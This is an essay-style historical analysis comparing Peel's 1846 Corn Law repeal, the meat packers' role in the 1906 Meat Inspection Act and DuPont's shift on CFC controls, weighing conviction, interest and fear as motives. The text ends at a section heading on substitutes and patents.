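British landowners had been buying railway shares for a decade by 1846, yet Conservative votes for repealing the Corn Laws jumped from one to 106 in under two years. McKeown, who explains repeal mainly by economic interests, accepted that they could not account for the jump. The deciding votes came from Conservatives who followed Peel and from Irish MPs who wanted to undo the union with Britain. *Political Economy and Peel's Repeal of the Corn Laws* (Irwin 1989) quotes McKeown's remark that neither group's economic circumstances had changed drastically since Peel took office. But the Irish potato crop had failed, and Peel had stopped defending the laws, which a well-funded lobby had been attacking for years.

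### The Anti-Corn Law League

The historian Richard Gaunt dates the founding of the Anti-Corn Law League, in Manchester, to 1838. That year Charles Villiers, MP for Wolverhampton, began proposing an annual Commons motion to repeal the Corn Laws. The League's leaders, Richard Cobden and John Bright, both had manufacturing interests, and large cotton firms provided much of its money. These firms expected foreigners who sold wheat in Britain to spend the proceeds on British cloth. According to figures McKeown cites, the League raised £7,000 to £8,000 in 1840, £50,000 in 1843 and £90,000 in 1844. Weatherup puts the total for 1845 above £116,000.

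The money paid for full-time clerks and fundraisers, newspapers, lecturers and tracts. By 1843 the League was distributing more than nine million pieces of literature a year, helped by the cheap postage the government introduced in 1840. In 1845 an exhibition of British manufactures at Covent Garden Theatre raised over £25,000.

The League also tried to change who could vote. After the Reform Act of 1832, a man who met the property qualification still had to be on the electoral roll, so the League worked to register its supporters and challenged the entries of protectionists. Peplow (2014), in *The 1846 Repeal of the Corn Laws*, thinks this allowed the League to get free traders elected in several constituencies. Weatherup calls the registration drives somewhat inefficient, but says they made MPs pay more attention to constituents who wanted repeal.

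Cobden later admitted that most of the League's founders had believed they had "some distinct class interest in the question". In public they talked about justice and religion. Speakers quoted the Bible against the landowners and commemorated the Peterloo Massacre of 1819, when soldiers killed people demonstrating for universal suffrage. They also attacked the Church of England over its tithes, which since 1836 had been money payments tied to the average price of wheat over the previous seven years. Expensive wheat therefore raised clergymen's incomes, and the League suggested that this was why the clergy supported the Corn Laws. The argument was aimed at Dissenters, the Protestants outside the established church, who were strongest in the industrial towns. The League thus included both of the groups Yandle describes, the self-interested "bootleggers" and the moral "Baptists".

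None of this had much effect on the MPs who switched in 1846. Peplow reports that Schonhardt-Bailey, who used local newspapers to trace the League's influence on voting, found that it made Liberal MPs more likely to vote for free trade but had a negligible effect on Conservatives. The pressure had also peaked years earlier. Irwin places its height in 1842 and 1843, when there were large public demonstrations and a bungled attempt to assassinate Peel. Trade then recovered and the unrest subsided, although the League's income kept growing.

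If anything, existing voters were pushing Conservatives to keep the tariff. Protectionist candidates won 16 of the 24 by-elections held between January and May 1846, while Parliament was debating repeal. Only seats that happened to fall vacant were contested, but the results are hard to reconcile with the simplest electoral-threat explanation, that MPs gave up the tariff to keep their seats.

### The potato failure

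Urgent reports that Ireland's potato crop had failed began to reach the government in October 1845. In a speech that Econlib reprints, Cobden said "Nature has stepped in" and argued that ministers should repeal the Corn Laws because of the famine, not because the League had demanded it.

Irwin thinks the crop failure explains when Peel acted, but not why. A prime minister who still believed in protection could have suspended the duties until the shortage passed. Peel told his cabinet in December 1845 that gradually relaxing protection would be the right policy "quite independently of present circumstances". His bill cut duties at once, but it would not remove the rest until 1849, too late to help families who were hungry in 1846.

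Protectionists doubted that there was an emergency. According to Hansard, one told the Commons that Ireland had exported nearly a million quarters of grain in the six months to January 1846, which he said did not look like a famine. But the crop failed again that year, and mass starvation followed. His figures do show that Ireland was short of money to buy food as well as short of potatoes, and repealing a British tariff could do little about the lack of money.

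The crop failure also mattered because, if ministers suspended the duties, Parliament would later have to restore them and deliberately make bread more expensive. Gaunt explains that Peel thought this impossible. Peel also rejected subsidising grain shipments from Britain to Ireland while keeping the Corn Laws, because it would transfer money from taxpayers to grain producers. The political scientist Iain McLean cites a cabinet memorandum of October 1845 for this objection in *‘The Politics of Corn Law Repeal’* (1990), his reply to McKeown.

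On 15 May Peel told MPs that they could have kept the old law a short time longer, but only through "a desperate conflict between different classes of society". Another run of bad harvests might then have forced them to change it on worse terms. In the speech, which The Peel Web's *Extracts from Peel's Speech on Repeal of the Corn Laws* reproduces in part, Peel argued for accommodation, saying that the landowners should settle now because they would have to concede more later.

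### How Peel changed his mind

Peel had never defended the Corn Laws as a way of propping up rents. In 1839 he told the Commons that the law was "practically at an end" unless it was consistent with improving the condition of the labouring class. According to Irwin, he gave three reasons for keeping protection as prime minister. Farmers bore special burdens, such as tithes, that foreign growers did not. Growing grain at home insured the country against losing foreign supplies. People had invested in farming under the existing law, so a sudden change would be unfair to them.

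Economists had not persuaded him otherwise. Many of them held that wages tended towards the minimum workers needed to live on, so cheaper bread would eventually mean lower wages. Suppose a labourer earns 10 shillings a week and spends 5 on bread. If bread becomes a fifth cheaper, he saves a shilling, but if his wage then drops to 9 shillings, he is no better off and his employer gets the gain. On this theory, repeal would not help the people Peel said he cared about most.

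Peel said he changed his mind after seeing what followed his 1842 cuts in the duties on grain and hundreds of other goods. Food became cheaper but wages did not fall, and people consumed more tea, coffee and sugar. He concluded that wages did not follow the price of food, and that the Corn Laws therefore made workers poorer. Irwin doubts that the tariff cuts caused the recovery that began in 1843, so Peel may have been right about wages for poor reasons. But Peel believed the evidence, and Irwin rejects the traditional story that economic theory converted him. Cobden had long disputed the economists' view of wages, and Peel said Cobden had helped persuade him.

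Peel then dealt with his own earlier objections. He proposed to relieve some of the special burdens by reforming highway and poor rates and cutting duties on seed. He answered the fairness objection with the three-year delay and the drainage loans. He dropped the insurance argument without explanation, perhaps because a crop failure at home had just shown the danger of relying on one source of food.

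Irwin's best evidence comes from private conversations. William Gladstone, then a junior colleague and later prime minister, recorded in early 1843 that Peel doubted whether he could keep defending the Corn Laws on principle. By the end of that year, Peel was telling him that the next change would be to abolish them. In 1844, the story goes, Peel crumpled his notes during a speech by Cobden and told the minister beside him, "You must answer this, for I cannot." Peel told Prince Albert in late 1845 that he had meant to announce his new view before the general election he expected in 1847, but the crisis in Ireland had given him an earlier opportunity.

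Meanwhile Peel kept defending the law in public. In 1844 he said that agriculture was entitled to protection on grounds of justice as well as policy. He did not concede to his own side until the summer of 1845 that expensive corn did not necessarily mean high wages. Since he spent two years defending a law he no longer believed in, he could also have given the Commons incomplete reasons for repealing it. Gladstone's notes are therefore better evidence of his reasons than any of the speeches.

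Stigler thought that none of this mattered much. In a passage that Irwin quotes, he wrote that England would have come to free trade anyway as farming declined and manufacturing grew, even if Cobden had stammered and Peel had been stupid. In July 1846 the Spectator also wrote that Cobden would have won "sooner or later", but it said the victory came that year because of Peel.

### Trustees and delegates

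Peel's conversion does not explain why about a third of his party followed him. Schonhardt-Bailey approaches this question by distinguishing MPs who act as trustees, voting on their own judgement of the national good, from those who act as delegates, voting the way their constituents want.

In *Ideology, party and interests in the British Parliament of 1841–47*, Schonhardt-Bailey (2003) used NOMINATE, which places legislators on a scale according to how they vote across many divisions. She then tried to separate the effects of party and constituency interests from those of MPs' own ideology. She argued that the Conservatives shared an ideology but were an alliance of MPs from farming districts and Peelites, whose districts leaned more towards free trade. Until 1846 the Peelites voted in line with general Conservative principles, and then they abruptly began voting more as their constituents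 preferred.

The theory explains the speed of the change, since pressure from constituents had built up for years while the Peelites ignored it. It leaves a puzzle, because many of these men had promised in 1841 to defend the Corn Laws. Pahre (2009), in *One case to rule them all*, points out that they voted as delegates but justified their votes as trustees, claiming to use their best judgement for the nation.

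To find what divided the party, Peplow used a classification tree, a method that repeatedly splits a group on whichever fact best separates those who voted one way from those who voted the other. Among Conservatives, the most informative fact was how an MP had voted in 1845 on Peel's proposal for a larger grant to Maynooth, a seminary for Catholic priests in Ireland. Nearly half the party had rebelled against it. Of the 241 Conservatives whom Peplow counts against repeal, 119 had also voted against the Maynooth grant. Wheat mattered mostly among the MPs who had supported the grant. In that group, those from counties that grew a lot of wheat tended to oppose repeal, while those from boroughs split almost evenly.

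Peplow's model classified about 80 percent of MPs correctly when it included the Maynooth vote and about 60 percent without it. The gain is smaller than it looks because, by his own count, a rule that every Conservative opposed repeal and everyone else supported it would have been right for 476 of 655 MPs, or 73 percent. He concludes that the Maynooth quarrel weakened Peel's authority and freed Conservatives to vote as their constituencies wished. Personal loyalty to Peel could also explain the result, since MPs who had stood by him over an unpopular measure in 1845 were likely to do so again. Irwin thinks allegiance to Peel was decisive for the Peelites.

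### A concession to save the aristocracy

Schonhardt-Bailey bases her explanation of how Peel won over his followers on a computer analysis of what MPs said. According to Boyer, she analysed 587 Commons speeches on trade policy made between 22 January and the final vote on 15 May 1846, and compared them with the debates of 1814–15, 1826–28 and 1842–44. She used Alceste, a program that divides texts into short passages and groups the passages by the words that tend to occur together. The researcher reads the typical words in each group, decides what theme they represent, and checks which speakers used that theme most.

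She found that protectionist MPs increasingly feared that the middle and working classes would unite to demand much more radical reforms than repeal. She attributed this fear largely to the League's propaganda. By the mid-1840s, in her account, the Peelites wanted a way to follow their constituents without betraying Conservatism. Peel gave them one by arguing that repeal would preserve the landed basis of Parliament.

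According to Hansard, Peel agreed with the protectionist leader on 4 May that Britain needed a "territorial aristocracy", one whose power rested on land. He said there would be a strong reason to keep the Corn Laws if they were essential to maintaining it, but argued that landowners would gain more influence by giving up protection than by insisting on it. He cited Edmund Burke, who thought the English aristocracy had lasted because it gave up privileges in time, while the French nobility had clung to theirs. He also pointed out that landowners had lost no influence by abandoning the rule that only men who owned land could sit in the Commons.

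In the same speech, Peel said that repeal would not reduce the value of land. He suggested that farms coming up for rent since his announcement had attracted as many tenants as before. He also called restrictions on commerce unjust. A landowner listening to him could have voted for repeal because he feared revolution, because he expected to lose nothing, or because he thought the tariff wrong.

Fear of reform could also be a reason to oppose repeal. According to Hansard, one protectionist peer told the Lords to reject the bill if they thought passing it would encourage agitation to lower the position of the aristocracy. He and Peel had the same fear but disagreed about whether a concession would calm the agitators or embolden them. Fear can explain the Peelites' votes for repeal only if they feared reform more than other Conservatives did, or thought a concession was more likely to work.

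### Why the Lords gave way

The House of Lords offers better evidence of fear, because peers had no constituents to follow. Schonhardt-Bailey concluded that they accepted repeal to delay challenges to their political power from the middle and working classes. Michael Lusztig, whom Weatherup cites, similarly argues that Peel thought the Reform Act had set a dangerous precedent for outside pressure on Parliament, and used repeal as a "preemptive strike" against further agitation for constitutional reform.

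The Duke of Wellington warned the peers about standing alone against the Crown and the Commons, but other parts of his speech made the choice look much less drastic. Some protectionists wanted the Lords to reject the bill and force an election. In the text that The Victorian Web reproduces, Wellington replied that an election was due within about a year anyway, and that the new Parliament could reconsider the matter before the old duties ended in 1849. A peer who was confident that voters favoured protection could therefore accept the bill and wait. Wellington also reminded the House that he had persuaded it to reverse itself over Catholic emancipation in 1829. Another page of The Victorian Web attributes the bill's passage to the military discipline he enforced on the peers, which would explain the result without any fear of revolution.

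### McLean, McKeown and Boyer

McLean explains repeal mainly through leadership. As Schonhardt-Bailey summarises his account, Peel and Wellington saw a threat to public order in Ireland and thought repeal was worth accepting to contain it and keep the Queen's government running. Peel then changed the subject of the debate from the protection of farmers, on which he would have lost, to the famine. McLean calls this kind of manoeuvre "heresthetic", a term from political science for winning by changing the issue on which people vote. *Irish Potatoes and British Politics* (McLean and Bustani, 1999) uses voting records and the principal actors' letters to explain why standard theories of political self-interest fit repeal so poorly.

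Schonhardt-Bailey objects that McLean largely ignores the MPs and peers who followed the two leaders. She agrees that leadership mattered, but thinks economic interests provided the necessary context for repeal, while ideas and institutions explain when and how it happened. McLean's account is also difficult on its own terms, because if the aim was public order in Ireland, it is hard to see how phasing out British grain tariffs would help. Irish MPs seem not to have expected much from it, since the potato failure had remarkably little effect on the demands of those who wanted to undo the union, according to McKeown.

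McKeown found no good evidence that ideology independently caused repeal. Peel wanted repeal for his own political reasons, and economic growth had created a Parliament that would pass it. McKeown explains the timing much as Lusztig does. Cobden seems to have thought that repeal came too soon, because in another three or four years his movement would have been strong enough to win a set of other reforms too. McKeown suspects that Peel agreed and acted early for that reason. If so, repeal was a textbook case of accommodation, but McKeown infers Peel's motive from what Cobden thought.

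Schonhardt-Bailey wrote that if the Commons had rejected repeal, a revolution like the French one of 1848 "may well have erupted in Britain", but Boyer found no evidence for this beyond a remark Peel made in 1848. The Chartists, the mass working-class movement of the time, demanded parliamentary reform and fair wages, not cheap corn, and Boyer says they never allied with the League. Weatherup notes that relations between the two movements had been frosty because Chartists saw free trade as a distraction from winning the vote. But he also cites historians who say the League's organisers later associated openly with the Chartists to frighten the government.

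Boyer is probably right that an alliance was unlikely. This weakens the claim that repeal prevented a revolution, but not the claim that some landowners voted for repeal because they feared one. Boyer accepts that some Conservatives may have had this fear.

Weatherup tries to combine these explanations by treating repeal as a critical juncture, a short period in which institutions can change dramatically and the choice made limits later ones. Industrialisation and the Reform Act were the permissive conditions, which weakened landowners' control over policy. The League, economic ideas and the fear of further reform were the productive conditions, which turned the opportunity into a new law. This helps explain the order of events, since the permissive conditions had existed for years before 1846. But Weatherup concedes that no evidence could disprove the claim that repeal was a critical juncture,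 and that on its own the concept is at best a convenient set of labels. We cannot use it to determine whether Peel's followers were convinced or afraid.

### Telling conviction from fear

A politician who acts from conviction can be expected to hold the view in private before the danger appears and to keep it when it becomes politically damaging, while one who acts from fear has reason to concede only enough to end the agitation.

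Peel's record mostly fits conviction rather than fear. Gladstone's notes date Peel's doubts to early 1843, almost three years before the potato failure, but the League's agitation was also close to its height then, so the date does not rule out fear. Peel did not act when the pressure was greatest. Peplow suggests that he may have waited so as not to appear to be giving in to the League, but a frightened man would have found waiting risky. He did not copy the opposition either. Irwin notes that Peel had written in favour of repeal a month before Lord John Russell, the Liberal leader, came out for it in late November 1845. Peel's reasoning about wages is also more specific than fear would require. He feared class conflict, and said so, but this was a further reason to do what he already thought right.

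There is much less evidence about the motives of Peel's followers. The speeches show which arguments MPs thought would persuade the House, and comparing them with earlier debates can show that alarm about reform had grown, but they are poor evidence of why MPs voted as they did. If the Peelites voted with their constituents while claiming to follow their own judgement, as Schonhardt-Bailey and Pahre hold, their stated reasons were not their real ones, and it would be odd to trust what they said about fear in the same speeches. Hansard also had no reporters of its own in this period, so the computer analysis used an edited version of what MPs said.

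Comparing votes with unrest in each MP's county is a way to test, without relying on speeches, whether worry about revolution influenced MPs. McKeown found that MPs for counties with riots in 1842 were more likely to switch towards freer trade, but this was among the weaker associations in his results. The test is rough because an MP could worry about revolution without a riot in his own county. Letters and diaries in which Peelites mentioned such worries before Peel announced his plan would be much better evidence.

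The harm that repeal did to Peel and his party is also evidence that he, at least, acted from conviction. In 1841 Lord Ashburton had said of protection, "that principle abandoned, the party is dissolved". Peel himself said in 1843 that he would replace the law if he found a better one, even if he lost power the next day. He resigned on 27 June 1846, having refused to fight an election on free trade, and on 29 June he named Cobden as the man who deserved the credit, according to The Peel Web. In the resignation speech he predicted that every monopolist would curse his name.

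McLean also uses this damage to the party to argue against the theory that Peel's supporters were protecting their jobs in government. Everybody knew that repeal might destroy the Conservative coalition, and the party did not regain secure power until 1874. But the party and the landed class had different things at stake. Landowners went on dominating Parliament for decades after their party broke up, as Peel had told them they would. The Conservatives gave up protection after about 1852, and Weatherup thinks this probably made their 1874 victory possible. They did not bring the tariff back even when cheap American grain flooded in during the 1870s and, by one estimate he cites, cut average farm incomes by 40 percent.

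## The meat packers and the Meat Inspection Act of 1906

Britain's landowners defended their tariff for thirty years before some of them voted to give it up. The large Chicago meat packers, by contrast, were asking the US government to inspect their meat by 1884, more than twenty years before Congress made inspection compulsory for most meat sold across state lines. When Congress passed that law in 1906, the packers accepted compulsory inspection in principle but fought over the terms.

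### Why the packers wanted inspectors

American butchers used to slaughter cattle near where the beef was eaten. In the 1870s and 1880s a few Chicago firms, led by Armour, Swift and Morris, began slaughtering on a huge scale and sending the carcasses east in refrigerated railway cars. This "dressed" beef was cheap and took business from local slaughterhouses. Critics called the firms the Beef Trust, although they never formed a legal trust.

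The packers also sold pork to Europe, where they first ran into trouble. Between 1879 and 1881 Germany and other countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked meat. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, puts American meat exports at $134 million in 1881 and $69 million a year later. He argues that European politicians used public health as an excuse to protect their own producers, but grants that some American pork was infected.

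At first the packers hesitated to ask for inspectors, because asking seemed like an admission that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds when they realised they could present inspection as a government seal of quality. In 1884 their lobbyist proposed voluntary inspection of exports, which the packers would pay for. Congress instead created the Bureau of Animal Industry, a federal office to control livestock disease. Nelson Morris and the lobbyist opposed the bureau, partly because they blamed veterinarians' alarming reports for the loss of exports.

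In the United States, local butchers called dressed beef "stale" or "dead" and accused the Chicago firms of using diseased cattle. Several states banned the beef until the Supreme Court overturned their laws in 1890. Historians disagree about how much customers cared. In *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*, Wade (1991) writes that customers liked the taste and the lower price and ignored the warnings. Puckett writes that local butchers had an advantage because people preferred fresh meat from nearby.

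Early in 1890 the Senate considered a bill to have officials inspect exports at the port and require salted pork to spend sixty days in salt. Armour sent a lobbyist, who got the inspections moved to Chicago and the salting rule limited to countries that demanded it. The Chicago Tribune reported that the packers found the result "entirely satisfactory", but Germany objected that nobody would inspect carcasses. In March 1891 Congress therefore required inspection of export animals before and after slaughter, and offered voluntary inspection of meat sold between states. Taxpayers paid for the inspections. Philip Armour told the Tribune there was "no objection to it on our part".

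The packers got most of what they hoped for. Meat exports rose from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900, although Germany kept its restrictions. But inspectors also condemned diseased animals, and the packers bore the loss, while a smaller firm without an inspector could sell the same meat. Some of the large packers secretly sold condemned meat to Americans, and in 1895 Congress set penalties for selling it across state lines.

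### *The Jungle* and the two reports

In February 1906 the socialist novelist Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* to expose the treatment of packinghouse workers. Readers were more alarmed by his descriptions of the meat, which included poisoned rats going into the hoppers, and meat sales fell.

President Theodore Roosevelt asked the Department of Agriculture to investigate. Its committee visited 18 Chicago plants that used federal inspection and three that did not. It found both clean and dirty conditions in the inspected plants, sometimes in the same room. The other three were generally unsanitary. This gave some support to the large packers' claim that inspection set them apart, though three plants is a small sample. The committee called Sinclair's story about the rats a deliberate misrepresentation.

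Roosevelt wanted a clearer answer, so he also sent Charles Neill, the commissioner of labor, and James Reynolds, a social reformer. They reported dirty floors, workbenches and meat containers, poor ventilation and badly placed toilets. They approved of how the plants handled chilled meat, and told a House committee that their criticisms applied only to canning and preserving. Wade, who is sceptical of Sinclair throughout, notes that the two men did not mention rats, but Klein, on History.com, says they found conditions as bad as those in the novel, or worse.

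Roosevelt used the Neill-Reynolds report as a threat. In a *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth*, he offered to withhold the report if he got his law, because he feared the economic damage from publishing it. Wadsworth was the New York rancher who chaired the House Agriculture Committee. On 31 May, after reading Wadsworth's proposed changes to the bill, Roosevelt called them ruinous and decided he had to release the report. He sent it to Congress on 4 June. The next day The Houston Post's *Revolting Conditions in Packing Houses* (1906) carried the packers' joint reply that their plants were clean.

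### Beveridge against Wadsworth

In May the Senate had passed an amendment by Albert Beveridge, a Republican from Indiana, to the annual agriculture funding bill. The amendment required federal inspection of meat sold between states or abroad, allowed the Department of Agriculture to set sanitary rules, and made the packers pay for the inspectors. Wadsworth and William Lorimer, a Chicago Republican, prepared a substitute with help from Louis Swift and Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Morris.

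| Point in dispute | Beveridge's amendment | Wadsworth's substitute | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of inspection | Packers pay | Taxpayers pay | Taxpayers pay |
| Date on canned meat | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Appeal to the courts | Agriculture secretary's decision final | Explicit right of appeal | No clause on appeals |
| Hiring of inspectors | Civil service rules | Rules waived for a year | Civil service rules |

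The packers won the dispute over who would pay for inspection. Wilson told the committee that the packers did not object to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". Three Democrats on the committee objected that the packers would escape punishment and receive a gift of $2 million a year from the Treasury. Two Republicans wanted to split the cost, with the government paying for inspection before and after slaughter and the packers paying for anything further. During the House debate, one Democrat mocked the idea that it would be an outrage to charge a millionaire packer five cents for a cow and three cents for a hog, according to the Morning Oregonian's *Meat Inspection Bill Is Passed* (1906). For a steer that yielded 500 pounds of beef, five cents came to a hundredth of a cent a pound.

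Roosevelt first urged Congress to make the packers pay for inspection. By 18 June, in his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Redfield Proctor* (1906), he was content with any of the proposed ways to fund it. Proctor chaired the Senate's agriculture committee. Roosevelt also did not insist that can labels carry a date, the Taranaki Daily News reported in *American Meat Trade* (1906). The packers kept dates off the labels, so shoppers could not use them to avoid old cans.

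Roosevelt fought much harder over the courts. Wadsworth's substitute let a packer appeal an inspector's ruling through three levels of officials. Anyone claiming injury from a ruling could then ask the local federal circuit court to review it. The three Democrats called this "a sword over the heads of the inspectors", since an inspector who could be taken to court over every condemned carcass might condemn fewer of them. *Mr. Roosevelt and the Meat Inspection Bill* (1906), published in The Commoner, the Democratic politician William Jennings Bryan's weekly paper, reprinted the letters that followed. Roosevelt told Wadsworth that his bill was "very, very bad" and complained that it seemed not to let inspectors into the plants at all hours. Wadsworth replied by citing the page and line of the bill that gave them this access.

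On 15 June Roosevelt admitted that mistake, but he still thought the court clause showed "a deliberate purpose to interfere with effective administration". Henry Adams, a Republican representative from Wisconsin, negotiated a compromise, and on 19 June the House passed a version without the clause. Roosevelt had won, but it is hard to say how much. Wadsworth told the House that packers could still go to a federal judge in Chicago, because the clause had only repeated a right they already had under the Constitution and existing law.

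The Senate gave way on cost and dates. *Meat Inspection Bill* (1906), a cable report in New Zealand's Manawatu Herald, described the packers as jubilant. Armour's company promised that "nobody in this country will give the law heartier support than we will".

### Small packers and exports after 1906

The law cost small packers more than large ones. Its sanitary rules required separate machinery for different products, such as pure lard and lard mixed with other fats. The large Chicago plants already had most of what they needed, while a small packer might have to rebuild. In 1908 small slaughterers complained that inspectors were condemning immense amounts of meat that some of their customers wanted to buy because it was cheap. A commission of doctors and veterinarians agreed that several of the condemnation rules could be relaxed without danger to consumers.

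Newman cites 1910 testimony that the number of interstate packers had fallen from 923 in 1906 to 300, and an estimate that the law had added three to five cents a pound to meat prices. Both figures came from packers who had reason to complain. The drop may include packers who stayed in business by selling only within their own states, where the federal law did not apply. If the price estimate is even roughly right, the law's other requirements cost hundreds of times more than the inspection fee that Congress argued about.

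Paying for inspection with public money may also have hurt small packers more than any member of Congress seems to have expected. Since inspectors' salaries came out of a limited budget, the Department of Agriculture had to decide which plants were worth an inspector, and a firm it judged too small had to give up interstate trade. If packers had paid a fee for each animal, a small plant could have covered part of the cost of its own inspection. The large packers had seen the bureau spend most of its money on big plants since 1891, so they may have understood that public funding favored them, but there is no direct evidence that they fought the fee for this reason.

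Newman also points to the large packers' profits. Armour earned 6 percent of its net worth in 1906 and over 9 percent in 1910. But 1906 was the year of the scandal, so profits would probably have recovered under any law. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919. That rise is easier to credit to the law, although the First World War also brought the largest firms enormous orders.

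Exports did not recover as they had after 1891. They fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914, and Newman blames *The Jungle*. He also notes that livestock had been scarce and the population growing since the turn of the century, which would have left less meat to export anyway. Exports reached $198 million in 1916 because European governments were buying for the war.

### Kolko, Libecap and public outrage

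The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big packers were "warm friends of regulation" because it mainly hurt their small competitors, which is the motive of raising rivals' costs. Wilson's testimony partly supports him. Wilson complained that his firm had carried condemnation losses for fifteen years while smaller firms had none, and he wanted Congress to remove the smaller firms' advantage.

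Newman accepts Kolko's account of who gained but corrects his account of the packers' aims. He finds no instance of them lobbying for a government-enforced cartel. They opposed Beveridge's bill, as they had opposed the bureau in 1884, and supported the law only after changing it. Newman is a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute and regards both meat laws as favours to special interests. He is quick to call reformers self-serving, but he bases this correction on specific quotations from packers at the time.

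Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, reverses Kolko's story for the 1891 Act, arguing that small businesses were using Congress against large ones. He links the Act to the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 and traces both partly to fear of the Chicago packers among local slaughterhouses and the farmers who sold them livestock. He found "no evidence of a major health issue" over beef at the time (quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*), but that finding does not cover the pork that Europe had banned.

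The traditional account credits public outrage for the Act. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Upton Sinclair* says the uproar over *The Jungle* prompted Beveridge to act, and Wade agrees that Congress "bowed to public opinion", though she thinks the novel was often false. Outrage explains the timing better than the packers' interests do, because the packers had enjoyed voluntary inspection since 1891 and Congress made it compulsory within five months of the book's publication. But outrage cannot explain why taxpayers paid for inspection or why the cans carried no dates, since a public angry with the packers had no reason to want either.

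*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review note, says that the largest packers first opposed federal oversight and came to support it after Sinclair's book. That order is wrong. The packers had asked for inspection before the book appeared, when no American law threatened them, which suggests that they really wanted it, at least for exports. The scandal made inspection compulsory and extended it to sanitation, and only the packers' support for those additions looks like accommodation.

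### Accepting the principle and contesting the price

The packers welcomed inspection in both 1890 and 1906 but tried to change its terms each time. In 1890 they changed where it happened and which meat it covered, and in 1906 they contested the cost, the dates and the inspectors' authority. By then they were less willing to pay than in 1884, when they had offered to finance the scheme themselves.

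The packers wanted a seal that buyers would trust, which weak inspection could not provide. Wadsworth told Roosevelt that the packers' "life depends upon it". When a senator forwarded suspiciously similar telegrams asking the government to announce that its inspection was thorough, Roosevelt replied in his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to E. J. Burkett* that this would be a lie until Congress passed a rigorous law. Papers Past's *Mr. Roosevelt's Desires*, a cable from New York, reported in June 1906 that the packers were preparing to accept rigid inspection, largely because of protests from British consumers. Strict inspection made the seal more valuable to them regardless of who paid for it, which may be why they gave up the court clause but held out over the money.

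The packers kept arguing about the price after the law passed. By the late 1910s, Thomas Wilson had accepted that condemnations were permanent and led a campaign for the government to destroy tubercular cattle on farms and ranches, before packers bought them. Taxpayers compensated the cattle's owners under the programme that followed.

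## DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

The large meat packers had asked for regulation early, but DuPont, the world's biggest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), fought controls on its product for twelve years. It then called for a worldwide limit in 1986 and a total phase-out in 1988.

CFCs are synthetic chemicals that do not burn, corrode metal or poison people. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel aerosol sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean circuit boards. They are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light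 that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

DuPont, which sold its CFCs as Freon, had 50 percent of the American market and 27 percent of the world market in 1985 (Smith 1998). CFC sales of about $600 million a year made up only 2 percent of the company's revenue and earned little profit. The patents had expired in the 1940s, and the industry had too many plants. After-tax operating income from CFCs was 1.6 percent of sales in the late 1970s and 3 percent in the early 1980s.

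### Twelve years of resistance

In 1974 a DuPont vice-president told Congress that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", according to the Multinational Monitor (1990). In a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, the company said it was prepared to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Greenpeace's hostile paper *Du Pont* contrasts this with a trade magazine's report the following month that DuPont's chairman had called the theory "a science fiction tale".

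*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), prepared with help from DuPont officials, gives the fullest account of the company's reasoning. In the 1970s DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results of research that it and other producers were funding. It also warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs.

In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most aerosol uses. Smith estimates that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. European governments refused to adopt a similar ban, so their companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market.

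When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend controls to other uses, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, and from then on argued that any further controls should be international. Pressure for regulation soon eased, as the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss caused by CFCs from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

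### From a limit to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. World CFC production was growing again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the standard atmospheric models assuming rising production, and nearly every scenario showed significant ozone loss.

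That September DuPont called for an international agreement to limit worldwide emissions. It still saw no immediate danger at current levels and did not propose cuts. It also wanted any further American rules to be consistent with that agreement. It said that substitutes could reach the market in about five years, but that "neither the market-place nor regulatory policy" had given anyone a reason to produce them.

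The Alliance, which had about 500 member companies, accepted international controls the same month. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that this was three months before formal negotiations opened. He described US industry as "more pragmatic than ideological" and the European Community as the main opponent of action. Company executives sat on European delegations, and the Americans once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

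The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but still maintained that the science justified a limit, not an immediate reduction.

DuPont changed its position again in March 1988. On 22 February three senators had reminded the company of its 1975 promise and asked it to stop making CFCs. The chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, though it set no date.

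### Substitutes and patents

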